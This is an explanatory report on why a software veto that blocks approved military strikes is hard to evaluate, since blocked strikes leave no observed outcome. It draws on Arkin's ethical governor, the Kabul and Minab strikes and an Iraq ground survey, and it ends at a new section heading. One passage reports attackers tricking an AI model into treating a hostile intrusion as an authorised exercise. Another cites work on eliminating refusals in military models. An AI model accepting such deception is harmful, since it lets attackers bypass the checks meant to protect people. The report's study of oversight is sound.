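# Judging Whether a Machine Veto Rightly Blocked a Strike When Blocked Strikes Have No Observed Outcome

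## How a machine veto over strikes works and why its blocks leave no outcome

A machine veto is software that can block a military strike after human officers have approved it, but cannot order or authorise one. The argument for it is that officers under pressure sometimes approve strikes they should have refused, and a mistaken strike can kill civilians, hit friendly troops or break the laws of war.

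The main difficulty is judging whether the blocks were right. When the veto allows a strike, investigators can examine what the weapon hit, but nobody sees what a blocked strike would have done. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem and have studied it mostly in bail, lending and fraud detection. An armed force could log every veto decision for years and still be unable to tell from the log what share of the blocks were right. A veto that protects one side in a war, or one kind of target, could leave the same log as a sound one.

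### The path of one request

The US Army's artillery command software, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), is a publicly documented example of how a strike moves from detection to firing. Hughes (1995), in *Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)*, followed one target through it. An intelligence sensor detects an enemy surface-to-surface missile and passes the target on digitally. AFATDS checks it against a list of high-priority targets, pairs it with a weapon, and compares the planned shot with the restrictive fire measures, the rules and boundaries that limit where units may fire. In Hughes's example, the shot would cross an air corridor, so an amber warning appears on the operator's screen. The operator accepts the mission, a message goes to the officers who coordinate with the air operations centre, and one of them approves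 or denies the mission. If approved, it goes to the firing unit.

Every refusal in that chain comes from a person. A machine veto would sit between the last human approval and the firing unit. It would receive a strike request, which is a proposed strike that officers have already approved. It would check the request against its rules, or against a model's estimate of what is at the target, and then pass it or block it.

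If the veto passes the request, the strike goes ahead and produces evidence, such as imagery of the damage, reports from the ground and sometimes an inquiry. Someone can use that evidence to judge whether the strike was wrong or sound, and that finding is the label. A strike is sound if it meets the force's stated standard of judgement, and wrong if it should not go ahead under that standard. If the veto blocks the request, the file holds only the request, a time and perhaps a reason. A blocked strike can have an outcome only if there is an override, which is a human decision to carry it out anyway.

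### Arkin's ethical governor

The most fully documented design of this family is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his students at Georgia Tech published in 2009. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe speeds. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the US Army Research Office had funded the wider project with $300,000 over three years. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a survey of programs that reason explicitly about ethics, reports that researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first implementation.

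The governor was meant for an armed robot, and it sat between the robot's own controller and its weapons. The proposals it checked therefore came from a machine, whereas a machine veto in the present sense checks proposals that people have approved. The checking itself carries over almost unchanged. It runs in this order:

1. **Identification.** The robot's sensors supply a class for the target, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a certainty λ. Before the mission, its planners set a threshold τ. If λ falls below τ the robot may not engage, though it can manoeuvre for a better look.
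2. **Prohibitions.** Each prohibition is a logical condition with a plain-language description attached. The one that protects cultural property, for instance, becomes true when the robot has identified a target and the target lies close to a cultural landmark. A single true prohibition is enough to suppress the attack. Prohibitions from the laws of war sit in a long-term store that nobody can alter without two-key permission, and those from a mission's rules of engagement sit in a short-term one.
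3. **Obligations.** The absence of a prohibition does not yet permit an attack. At least one obligation must also apply, such as an instruction to engage enemy convoys. Without one, the governor suppresses the attack.
4. **Proportionality.** The governor searches through the available weapons and release positions for a combination that would destroy the target with the least collateral damage. A table sets how much damage is acceptable at each of five levels of military necessity. At level 2, low collateral damage is permissible and medium damage is forbidden. If no combination passes, the attack does not go ahead.

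When the governor suppresses an attack it notifies the robot's planning software and the human operator, and names the constraint responsible.

Arkin's group demonstrated the prototype in simulation. In one scenario, a drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applies and the governor suppresses the attack. In another, an enemy convoy has stopped near a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself and an obligation does, so the governor looks for a release position. It finds one that spares both buildings and allows the strike, although it may kill the people in the taxi. The weapon statistics and damage limits were hypothetical. These runs show that the logic executes as designed, but they don't test whether the governor would decide correctly about real targets, because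 in both scenarios the simulated drone had already identified the enemy with confidence.

The design also lets humans overrule the machine in either direction. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that a red button would stop the robot from shooting, and a positive override would let the operator insist on an attack the robot had declined. In a positive override, the system first gives its reasons for refusing. Two people must then sign off on the attack, and a message goes to military lawyers for later review, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal engagements.

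Critics have concentrated on the identification step. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that in wars where fighters may wear no uniform, even people find it very hard to tell them from civilians, and asks how anyone could ensure that a robot with a governor classifies such situations correctly. Arkin's group had listed accurate target discrimination as a major assumption of its work and believed technology would eventually meet it. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) objects to autonomous weapons in general because machines cannot read the subtle cues by which people signal their intentions, an objection that also applies here.

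The objection matters for evaluation because the two possible errors leave very different evidence. If a governor misidentifies a farmer as a fighter, it can permit a wrong strike that satisfies every rule, and somebody may investigate the death. The opposite error blocks a sound strike and leaves only a log entry.

### The proposals of 2026 and why commanders resist them

Interest in machine checks on lethal orders revived in 2026, for reasons that Arkin's group did not have to consider. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, began with a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers got an AI model to treat a hostile intrusion as an authorised exercise. If an enemy can bypass a model's restraints this way, Oktenli argued, the binding check on its actions should sit outside the model, at the point of action, and preferably rest on hardware that the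 model does not control. Before a high-stakes action, the system should pause for a limited time and abort if authorisation has not arrived. The level of authority required should also depend on the target, so a system might reposition itself freely but need a human's explicit approval to strike near protected civilian infrastructure.

Oktenli's layer checks the authority behind an action and leaves the human who authorises it to judge whether it is wise or lawful. A veto on strikes that humans have already approved is a different check, but it would be harder to evaluate if it shared the layer's default to inaction. Some blocks would then occur only because a signature came late or a link failed. Those blocks would give no information about the target, and an evaluator who counted them together with blocks on the merits would be mixing procedural or technical failures with judgments about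 the strike.

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, comes closer to a veto over human orders. Torges worries that automation removes the soldiers who might have refused an unlawful order, so that whoever controls the top of the network controls all of it. He borrows three kinds of safeguard from the command of nuclear weapons. One ensures that forces act only on genuine orders, and another limits how much of the force any single compromised point can reach. The third, which he calls soundness of command, checks the orders given at the top, either by requiring more than one party to commit the force or by allowing refusals further down on narrow criteria such as legality. He models these refusals on the human soldier, who owes general obedience but may refuse an order that is "manifestly unlawful". A veto this narrow would interfere little with ordinary operations,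 but it would also miss a good deal, since it would allow a lawful order based on a mistaken identification.

Torges expects the soundness checks to be the hardest to get adopted. Commanders want authentication and containment because these protect their control. A soundness check constrains commanders by checking the orders themselves, and commanders usually have to agree before anyone can install it.

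A public quarrel in early 2026 partly supports that expectation. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its AI model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted access for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either use, but according to Breaking Defense (2026) he also said it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive that he would not let a company object to individual use cases, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). In a statement reposted as *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. In August a federal judge ruled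 for Anthropic against the government's retaliatory measures, according to PBS News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

Some suppliers share the department's impatience with refusals. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), who work for the military AI firm EdgeRunner AI, argue in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* that models for soldiers should not refuse any legitimate question.

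Neither case involves a veto over strikes. Anthropic's limits were a supplier's contract terms, and refusing a question is very different from blocking a missile. A veto might meet less hostility if the force wrote the rules itself, because no outside company would have the power to refuse. But Torges's argument about incentives would still apply, because commanders would have to consent to software that can stop their own orders.

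### Whether any force has fielded one

Public sources name no armed force that has fielded a machine veto in the sense used here. They describe software that proposes, sorts or warns. AFATDS comes closest because it flags violations automatically, but in Hughes's account a person responds to the warning. It remains in service, and the Modern War Institute's *Torrence Coalition Fires Quick Reference* (2025) gives crews a procedure for feeding Polish and British data into it. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes a newer Pentagon system, Agent Network, launched in June 2026, which turns intelligence into options for commanders within seconds and leaves target selection to humans.

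The better-documented trend in current wars is towards machines that help find targets while human checks weaken. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) examines Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. It concludes that human oversight often meets the formal requirement for a person in the loop, but that automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion, and other pressures undermine it. Arkin told *Communications of the ACM* that he did not know whether the Defense Department would ever use the ethical governor. The later application on record is a medical version from 2017, which monitored interactions between Parkinson's patients and their caregivers and stepped in with words or gestures.

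US policy neither requires a machine veto nor plainly excludes one. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Oktenli objects that the directive has no mechanism to enforce this. Human Rights Watch reports that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 apparently dropped the requirement. Congress may instead strengthen human control. MeriTalk describes a bill from Adam Schiff that would require a designated human commander to keep final authority over any use of force involving autonomous or semi-autonomous AI weapons. The bill targets machines that fire, but a commander who could not override a machine's block would arguably also lack final authority.

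The lack of public reports of a machine veto is only weak evidence that none exists. A Congressional Research Service document found no public sign of a frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon, but also noted that the department has not disclosed the full range of its uses for these models. Congress receives a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but that category may not include software that only prevents strikes. It is not publicly known whether the United States or anyone else is running a classified veto. The discussion of testing below therefore draws on designs, theory and other fields where a decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome that would show whether it was right.

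### How software that can only refuse still steers

A veto can lead to deaths by preventing a sound strike, for instance when the target was a missile launcher about to fire. It also has a less obvious effect, which appears only over many requests.

In an invented example, a government is fighting two militias, one in the north and one in the south, and its officers want equal pressure on both. They approve 500 strike requests against each. The veto blocks 180 of the northern requests (36%) and 20 of the southern ones (4%). That leaves 320 strikes in the north and 480 in the south, so the planned even split becomes 40 to 60. Humans approved every strike that took place, but the veto's blocks made the southern militia the main target.

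The veto has more influence when officers request more strikes than they can carry out. It can only remove strikes, so if officers request only what they need, it can only shrink the plan. If they request ten strikes for every one they can carry out, a veto that blocks nine in ten in effect determines the campaign. Officers also adapt, and those who see northern requests blocked will send fewer of them. The bias then lies in which strikes officers request, and the veto's log doesn't include the requests they never sent. Oktenli similarly argues that, in autonomous systems, a control that examines each action in isolation cannot detect harm that comes from the sequence of actions.

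A veto shows favouritism if it blocks equally sound, or equally wrong, requests at different rates depending on whom or what they affect. Unequal blocking alone does not prove this. If the northern militia hides among civilians and the southern one camps in the desert, many more northern requests might be wrong, and a good veto would block many more of them. To distinguish favouritism from a real difference between the requests, an investigator would need to know how many of the blocked requests were wrong.

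### Selective labels

That missing number has a close counterpart in criminal courts. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A central question is whether the defendant would come back to court if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) explains that this can be observed only if the judge releases the defendant. A detained defendant stays in jail until the trial, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes, so nobody learns whether that defendant would have returned. Data have selective labels when the decision under study determines which outcomes anyone observes.

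In the strike case, a blocked request corresponds to a jailed defendant, an allowed request to a released one, and a wrong strike to a failure to appear in court. An analyst cannot assume that the blocked requests resemble the allowed ones, since a veto that works at all blocks requests because they differ from the ones it allows. *The Selective Labels Problem* stresses that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, and that the decision-maker may have acted on information missing from the data.

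The parallel is imperfect because calling a strike wrong takes a judgement that is often contested, whereas failure to appear in court is a fairly plain fact.

Every strike request falls into one of four cells. The table assumes that nobody overrides a block.

| | The strike is wrong | The strike is sound |
|---|---|---|
| **The veto blocks it** | Rightful block (**never seen**) | Wrongful block (**never seen**) |
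| **The veto allows it** | Missed block (visible afterwards, if someone investigates) | Sound strike allowed (visible afterwards, if someone investigates) |

The log records the total for the top row, the blocked strikes, but not how many of those blocks were rightful, which is the top-left cell. Without that number, an overseer can't calculate most of the figures they would want. The share of blocks that were right is the number of rightful blocks divided by all blocks. The share of wrong strikes that the veto caught is the number of rightful blocks divided by the sum of rightful and missed blocks. The base rate, the share of all requests that are wrong, is that same sum divided by all requests.

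In the example of the two militias, suppose investigators examine all 800 strikes that went ahead and find 5% of them wrong in each region (16 of the 320 in the north and 24 of the 480 in the south). The veto missed those 40, but how many of the 200 strikes it blocked would have been wrong is unknown. The base rate of wrong strikes among all 1,000 could therefore be anything from 4% to 24%, and the share of blocks that were right could be anything from none to all.

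Two very different vetoes fit these figures exactly. The first is excellent. Wrong requests were far more common in the north (196 of 500) than in the south (44 of 500), and the veto blocked 200 of the 240 wrong strikes and no sound ones. The second veto cannot tell wrong strikes from sound ones. In this case, 25 of the 500 requests in each region were wrong, and the veto blocked 36% of northern requests and 4% of southern ones at random. On average, it stopped 9 wrong strikes in the north and 1 in the south, along with 190 sound ones. Both vetoes produce the same number of blocks in each region and leave 16 missed blocks in the north and 24 in the south, so the error rate among the strikes that went ahead is also the same.

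## What a right block is, and how well strike outcomes are known

The two vetoes in the militia example differ only in how many of their blocks were rightful. To count rightful blocks, a force must first decide what makes a strike wrong. It can judge the decision to strike by what people knew at the time, or by what the strike did or would have done if it had not been blocked, and the same block can be rightful by one standard and wrongful by the other.

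### Two standards for the same strike

The best-known legal source for judging a decision by the information available at the time is the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general. In late 1944, as his army retreated from Finland into Norway with Soviet troops behind it, he had it destroy housing, bridges, roads and ports across the province of Finnmark. The Soviet pursuit was much weaker than he had expected. A US tribunal at Nuremberg tried him, and the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reprints the judgment. The judges accepted that, in retrospect, the evidence could well show that the destruction had not been militarily necessary, but they acquitted him on this charge because they felt obliged to judge "the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". Cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible, and the gun emplacements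 and foxholes still visible in Finnmark showed that his army had expected an attack.

Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule. The related reasonable commander test compares a decision with what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information reasonably available. The two can give different results, since an officer may be honest but careless. The announcement of Swedish Defence University's 2021 conference on the case, *Honest Errors?*, describes the relation between them as poorly understood and raises the question of what "reasonably available" would mean for a non-human decision-maker.

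The reasonable commander test is easier to use for evaluating a veto. Software has no honest belief to examine, but an evaluator can ask whether a reasonable officer with the same information would have refused the strike. Under the **information standard**, a strike is wrong if a reasonable commander would have refused it on the information reasonably available at the time. That can include information nobody sought. The Nuremberg judges held that a commanding general in occupied territory must ask for more information when his reports are inadequate, and cannot use his failure to ask as a defence.

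The **outcome standard** judges a strike by the true facts, regardless of what anyone believed. A strike is wrong if, on those facts, it breaks the force's rules, for instance because the target was not military or the harm to civilians was excessive for the military gain. The argument for this standard is that a veto exists to keep civilians and friendly troops alive, and a strike can kill them even when the case for it was well argued.

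The main objection to judging decisions by their outcomes comes from decision theory. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, points out that outcomes depend partly on chance, so a careful decision can score worse than a reckless one. Averaging over several hundred strikes removes much of the luck, but only if the strikes with known outcomes are a fair sample of all requests, and selective labels make that unlikely. Under the information standard, the difficulty is that somebody has to supply the labels. Helzner wanted a key of correct choices for a study of insurance claims but concluded that he could not produce a credible one, because it would be costly and would depend on which experts he asked.

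### Where the standards disagree

Each standard gives a different verdict on the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Three days earlier, a bomber had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at the airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed the responsible command, described the strike in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before it, his officers received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks, which repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. When one stopped at a compound they associated with ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, they followed it for about eight hours and concluded that men were loading explosives into its boot. They then destroyed it with a single missile.

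The car carried no threat, and the strike killed three men and seven children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people under oath. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), he concluded that the officers had genuinely believed they faced an imminent threat, that their use of the rules of engagement was understandable given the information they had, and that nobody had broken the law. The strike was wrong under the outcome standard, but Said's findings suggest it was sound under the information standard.

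They don't quite settle the question, because a strike can be lawful and still fall short of what a force asks of its officers. Said also found execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. A force that is grading software, not deciding whether to prosecute someone, is free to set its bar above the legal minimum. By that standard, it could judge the strike wrong on the information available too.

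Suppose a machine veto had blocked the strike. Ten people would have lived, and nobody would have known they had been in danger. The commanders would have seen rocket fire. McKenzie said that less than 24 hours after the strike, rockets were fired at the airport from the compound where the car had first stopped and from places near its route. The commanders would reasonably have suspected that the veto had let the attackers go.

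The two standards can also disagree in the opposite direction. Officers might approve a strike based on a rumour and happen to hit a real rocket crew. Blocking that strike would have been rightful under the information standard but wrongful under the outcome standard.

### What exactly is missing after a block

The missing outcome of a blocked strike has three parts, which differ a good deal in how hard they are to recover.

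One part is the facts about the target, including who was there at that moment and whether the target was military. These facts exist whether or not anyone fires, so an investigator can learn them without a strike. On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on land that had belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images described in the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) show that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. If a veto had blocked that strike, an analyst with those images could have established within hours that the building was a school.

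Some facts about a target can soon stop being true. In *The Uncounted*, an investigation of the US-led air war against Islamic State in Iraq, Khan and Gopal (2017) traced one strike to a local official who had seen a mortar under some trees in the town of Qaiyara and sent in the coordinates. The fighters had moved the mortar by the time the coalition acted, and the strike killed five members of a family who lived nearby. An investigator who wants to know what was at a target at the time of the veto decision has to look soon afterward or find images from that hour.

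The weapon's effect is the part an analyst can model. Planners do this before every deliberate strike. Khan and Gopal describe specialists who study three-dimensional computer models to choose the angle of attack. An evaluator can use the same kind of model to estimate the deaths and damage a blocked strike would have caused, but the estimate is only as good as the facts about the target. In Kabul, planners set the missile to explode inside the car to limit the harm around it, and they expected no civilian deaths because they believed the compound was clear.

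The remaining unknown is how sparing the target changed later events. Observers can watch what a spared target does next, but they can't see what would have happened if the target had been destroyed. If a militia leader survives because of a block and then orders an attack, his deputy might have ordered the same attack had the leader been killed. The two outcomes can't be compared directly for any single strike, including one that went ahead, since nobody sees what the dead would have done. McKenzie faced this problem at his briefing, when he said that his forces had thwarted other attacks in Kabul and added that "it's very difficult to prove the negative".

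Evaluators can often do without the comparison, because most of the usual reasons for calling a strike wrong concern the other two parts. Officers at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar told Khan and Gopal that their whole approval process served to establish whether the target was really Islamic State and whether attacking it would harm civilians nearby. The survey also gives a rough idea of how much the target facts alone can settle. In about half of the strikes that had killed civilians, Khan and Gopal could find no Islamic State target nearby. Such strikes are wrong under the outcome standard whatever the weapon would have done. In about a third of the deadly strikes, fighters seemed to have been among the population. Judging strikes of that kind also requires estimating the harm and the target's value.

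A strike veto can be easier to evaluate than a bail decision because an evaluator can sometimes check the target facts directly. Bail has no counterpart to these facts. Whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court depends on a choice the defendant had not yet made at the hearing, so no observation made that day could show it. The statistical methods developed for bail therefore mostly try to infer the missing outcome from other defendants.

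The missing outcome is even easier to work out in one case from aviation. Since 2014, US F-16 fighters have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. Its computer constantly predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot is about to run out of room to recover, the system takes the controls, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb. Like a veto, it overrules a human and prevents the event that would have proved it right. But engineers can use the recorded flight data to calculate where the aircraft would have been a few seconds later without the recovery. They have to guess only whether the pilot would have pulled up unaided, and a pilot who had blacked out almost certainly would not have.

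A few of a strike veto's blocks would be of this kind. In Hughes's account of AFATDS, the planned shot crossed an air corridor. If a veto blocked such a shot, an analyst could use its trajectory and the tracks of nearby aircraft to compute whether it would have hit one. The analyst could not use this method to determine whether the men in a car are militants.

The methods in the later sections differ in which standard they serve and which part of the missing outcome they recover:

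| Method | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The veto's log alone | Neither standard, since it holds decisions without labels |
| Overrides, outages and differences between officers | The outcome standard, using strikes that went ahead |
| Tests of the record for favouritism | Whichever standard produced the labels, if there are any |
| Silent runs and random release | The outcome standard |
| Randomised trials | The outcome standard and, on average over many strikes, the later consequences of having a veto |
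| Planted test requests | Mostly the information standard: whether the veto decides correctly on a file whose right answer the testers know |
| Expert review of blocked requests | The information standard, if reviewers see only what was available at the time |
| Later observation of spared targets | The target facts, and a glimpse of the consequences |

### The ground survey in Iraq

Several of these methods rely on strikes that went ahead, and assume investigators can tell afterwards whether a strike was wrong. The air war in Iraq is the best test of that assumption because somebody checked the official results on the ground.

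Between April 2016 and June 2017, Khan and Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq. For their systematic sample, they chose three areas: the centre of the small town of Shura, the centre of Qaiyara, and Aden, a densely populated neighbourhood of Mosul. They visited all 103 sites that aircraft had hit there while Islamic State was in control. They interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, compared satellite images from before and after each strike, and checked each allegation with local administrators, security forces or health officials.

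They then had to work out whose aircraft had carried out each strike, because the Iraqi Air Force had been bombing too. Coalition analysts compared the 103 locations with their own strike log and classed 30 as probable coalition strikes, meaning the log had a strike within 50 metres. Six of those 30 had killed civilians, at least 21 people in total. With a looser limit of 600 metres, the number of strikes rose to 65, of which 15 had killed civilians, at least 54 in total. Either way, about one strike in five had killed a civilian. The coalition's own data gave 89 such strikes out of more than 14,000 in Iraq, or one in 157, so the rate found on the ground was 31 times as high.

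That ratio compares an official rate for all of Iraq, including strikes on targets far from any houses, with a survey of three built-up areas where bombs were more likely to kill bystanders. Khan and Gopal argue that their sample, if anything, understated the rate, because it left out western Mosul and everything after December 2016, when more ground commanders gained the power to call in strikes. The sample is also small. If the 30 probable coalition strikes were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 10% to 37%. Even 10% is about fifteen times the official figure, so sampling error can't explain the gap, though the choice of areas could explain part of it. Airwars (2017), a group that monitors civilian deaths from airstrikes, reported that the coalition had still not responded publicly three weeks after publication.

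The undercount had fairly ordinary causes. The coalition's own crews and analysts, who watched aerial video, reported most of the deaths it acknowledged. The coalition did not routinely send investigators to the sites, citing access and security. It rejected most outside reports, usually because its log showed no strike at that time and place, but the log had gaps. Although the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on Qaiyara's water plant, analysts told Khan and Gopal that it had probably not hit the plant, because the nearest logged strike was 600 metres away.

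One case in the survey suggests that such labels can be wrong as well as missing. In September 2015 the coalition bombed the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother in Mosul, killing four members of the family, and published the footage as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. Its intelligence had apparently confused the houses with a nearby compound that Islamic State had already left. Drones had filmed the property for 95 minutes in total. The analysts saw no weapons and took this as consistent with an enemy who hides them. They saw no women or children outside and did not consider that women rarely went out under Islamic State. Within weeks, an internal assessment judged the report of civilian deaths credible, but the coalition left the deaths out of its public count for more than a year, which a spokesman attributed to an administrative oversight. Investigators who later examined the strike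 found the targeting process sound.

The first label for this strike came from the same belief that led to it. The officers thought the houses were an Islamic State command centre, so the coalition announced that it had destroyed an enemy facility, though the video's caption gave a different kind of facility. Labelling errors like this concentrate in the strikes where the intelligence was wrong, which are the strikes a veto is supposed to catch. An evaluator who relied on the first record would have judged a veto system correct for letting this strike proceed.

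The rules allow some expected civilian harm if the target is important enough, so a strike that kills a civilian is not necessarily wrong, and "one in five" is not an estimate of the share of wrong strikes. But if about half of the deadly strikes had no visible military target, then roughly one strike in ten in these areas was wrong under the outcome standard for that reason alone. This figure is rough because a target may have moved away before the bombs fell, or left no trace for visitors to find a year later.

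### How the verdict on Kabul changed

The label on the Kabul strike changed from sound to wrong in 19 days. On 30 August 2021, the day after the strike, General Hank Taylor told reporters that it had hit its target and mentioned a "significant secondary explosion", according to Rev's *Pentagon John Kirby & Hank Taylor Press Briefing Transcript August 30* (2021). A second explosion would have meant that the car had carried a bomb. By then, Central Command had acknowledged that civilians might have died, but its leaders kept defending the strike. A reporter later reminded McKenzie that General Mark Milley had called it "righteous" on 1 September.

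On 17 September McKenzie announced that the strike had been a mistake. The fireball had been much larger than a Hellfire missile should produce, and the officers had taken this as a sign of explosives in the car. The investigators could not rule out a small amount of explosive material, but decided that the most likely cause was a propane tank just behind the car. They also found that video the strike team had from the beginning showed a few partly hidden figures moving in the compound.

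Few strikes get as much attention as the one in Kabul. As many as six drones had watched the compound that morning, international journalists were in the city, and The New York Times had published a video investigation by the time of McKenzie's announcement. An evaluator who stopped reviewing the case after two weeks would still have recorded the strike as sound and correctly allowed. If the first label on such a closely watched strike was wrong, first labels on night-time strikes in places journalists can't reach deserve less trust.

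### Minab and the missing official finding

The attack on the Minab school killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Arab News puts the total at 168 or more. The Los Angeles Times reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Within days, US investigators thought the United States was probably responsible, two officials told Reuters (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) recounts that by 11 March the press had reported a preliminary finding that the United States carried out the strike using outdated target data.

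The public still has no official finding. In July, President Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the investigators had nearly finished their report months earlier. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defence Secretary Hegseth were planning to hold it back until after the midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. Bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release. An evaluator inside the Pentagon may already have a label for this strike, but an evaluator outside has to rely on leaks and other people's inquiries.

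The most authoritative outside inquiry is the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran. According to the Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded on 17 September that the United States knew of a substantial risk that it was hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The mission also attributed to US forces a strike on a sports centre in the city of Lamerd that killed or injured 22 civilians. Central Command had said in March that it launched no strikes into Lamerd that day, so the two sides disagree about whether there was a US strike there for investigators to label.

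The accounts of Minab also differ on the cause. According to the UN mission, US forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said the targeting database still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. They said the order to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours had left little time for checks, and that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had reviewed the site. Hegseth had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one. Some officers had assumed that Maven, Palantir's targeting software, would flag stale intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence.

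The Minab strike shows that the information standard does not specify whose information counts. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The officers' file identified the school as an enemy base, so the strike looked sound to them, but it was wrong given everything the armed forces knew. A veto with access to both systems might have blocked it, and a reviewer who saw only the officers' file would have marked that block as wrongful. A force that grades its veto by the information standard therefore needs to decide in advance what its reviewers may see. The Nuremberg judges insisted that a general must ask for missing information, which favours counting more than what was in the officers' file.

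Since the strike, Palantir has given Maven a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags anything that should disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. As described, the function issues warnings rather than vetoes, but the same question applies to its results. Nobody has published how many targets it flagged, how many of the flags were correct, or how many bad targets it failed to flag.

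### How undercounting distorts a veto's score

An invented example shows how labels like these affect an evaluation. A veto receives 1,000 strike requests and blocks 200 of them. Of the blocked strikes, 120 would have been wrong, and 80 of the 800 allowed strikes were wrong. So 60% of the blocks were right, and the veto stopped 60% of the 200 wrong strikes. Now suppose that investigators recognise only one wrong strike in four, and that the force had also carried out all the blocked strikes and investigated them in the same way, so that they have labels too.

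| | Truth | What investigators record |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong strikes among the 800 allowed | 80 (10%) | 20 (2.5%) |
| Wrong strikes among the 200 blocked | 120 (60%) | 30 (15%) |
| Share of all wrong strikes that the veto caught | 60% | 60% (30 of 50) |

The undercount makes the veto look safer and more obstructive than it is. Only 2.5% of the strikes it allowed appear to have been wrong, so it seems to let few wrong strikes through. But 85% of its blocks appear to have stopped sound strikes, and a commander who saw that number would probably switch the veto off. The estimated share of wrong strikes that the veto caught is correct only because investigators overlooked the same fraction of wrong strikes among those it blocked as among those it allowed.

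That figure is also wrong if the labels for blocked and allowed strikes come from different sources. Suppose expert reviewers correctly identify all 120 wrong strikes among the blocked requests, while field investigators still find only 20 of the 80 that the veto missed. The veto then appears to have caught 120 out of 140 wrong strikes, or 86%, when it actually caught 120 out of 200, or 60%. Better evidence about the blocked strikes has made the estimate worse because the evidence about the allowed strikes did not improve with it.

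The share of wrong strikes that are recognised may be lower than one in four. If the 31-fold gap in Iraq came entirely from undercounting, the coalition had recognised about 3% of the strikes that killed civilians. Sound strikes can also be mislabelled as wrong. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the coalition, complained that its critics relied on scant information from questionable sources, and an enemy has a strong incentive to present a sound strike as a massacre. If false allegations were accepted for 2% of 720 sound strikes, they would add about 14 to the 20 wrong strikes on record.

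Undercounting does the most damage when it is uneven. Airwars' director told Khan and Gopal that his group was probably missing more deaths in Iraq than elsewhere, because local reporting there was weaker. Suppose the 800 allowed strikes are split equally between two regions, with 40 wrong strikes in each. The north has reporters and working hospitals, and investigators recognise half of the wrong strikes there, but only one in ten in the south. They would therefore record 20 wrong strikes in the north (5%) and 4 in the south (1%). The veto would look laxer in the north, though it treated both regions alike. Engineers who used these labels to adjust it would tighten it in the north and loosen it in the south, where most wrong strikes go unrecognised.

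A force can correct for this if it measures how much it is missing, as Khan and Gopal did. It would send teams to a random sample of strike sites, say 200 of the 800, and compare their findings with the existing record. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded the air operations centre in Qatar, agreed with Khan and Gopal that finding the truth would take both the view from the air and conversations on the ground. If the teams find 20 wrong strikes where the record has 5, investigators are recognising about a quarter, and the force can multiply its recorded totals by four. The force would have to sample each region separately, because a single correction for the whole country would multiply both the 5% and the 1% by the same number, and the veto would still look five times as lax in the north.

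## What the veto's log can and cannot prove

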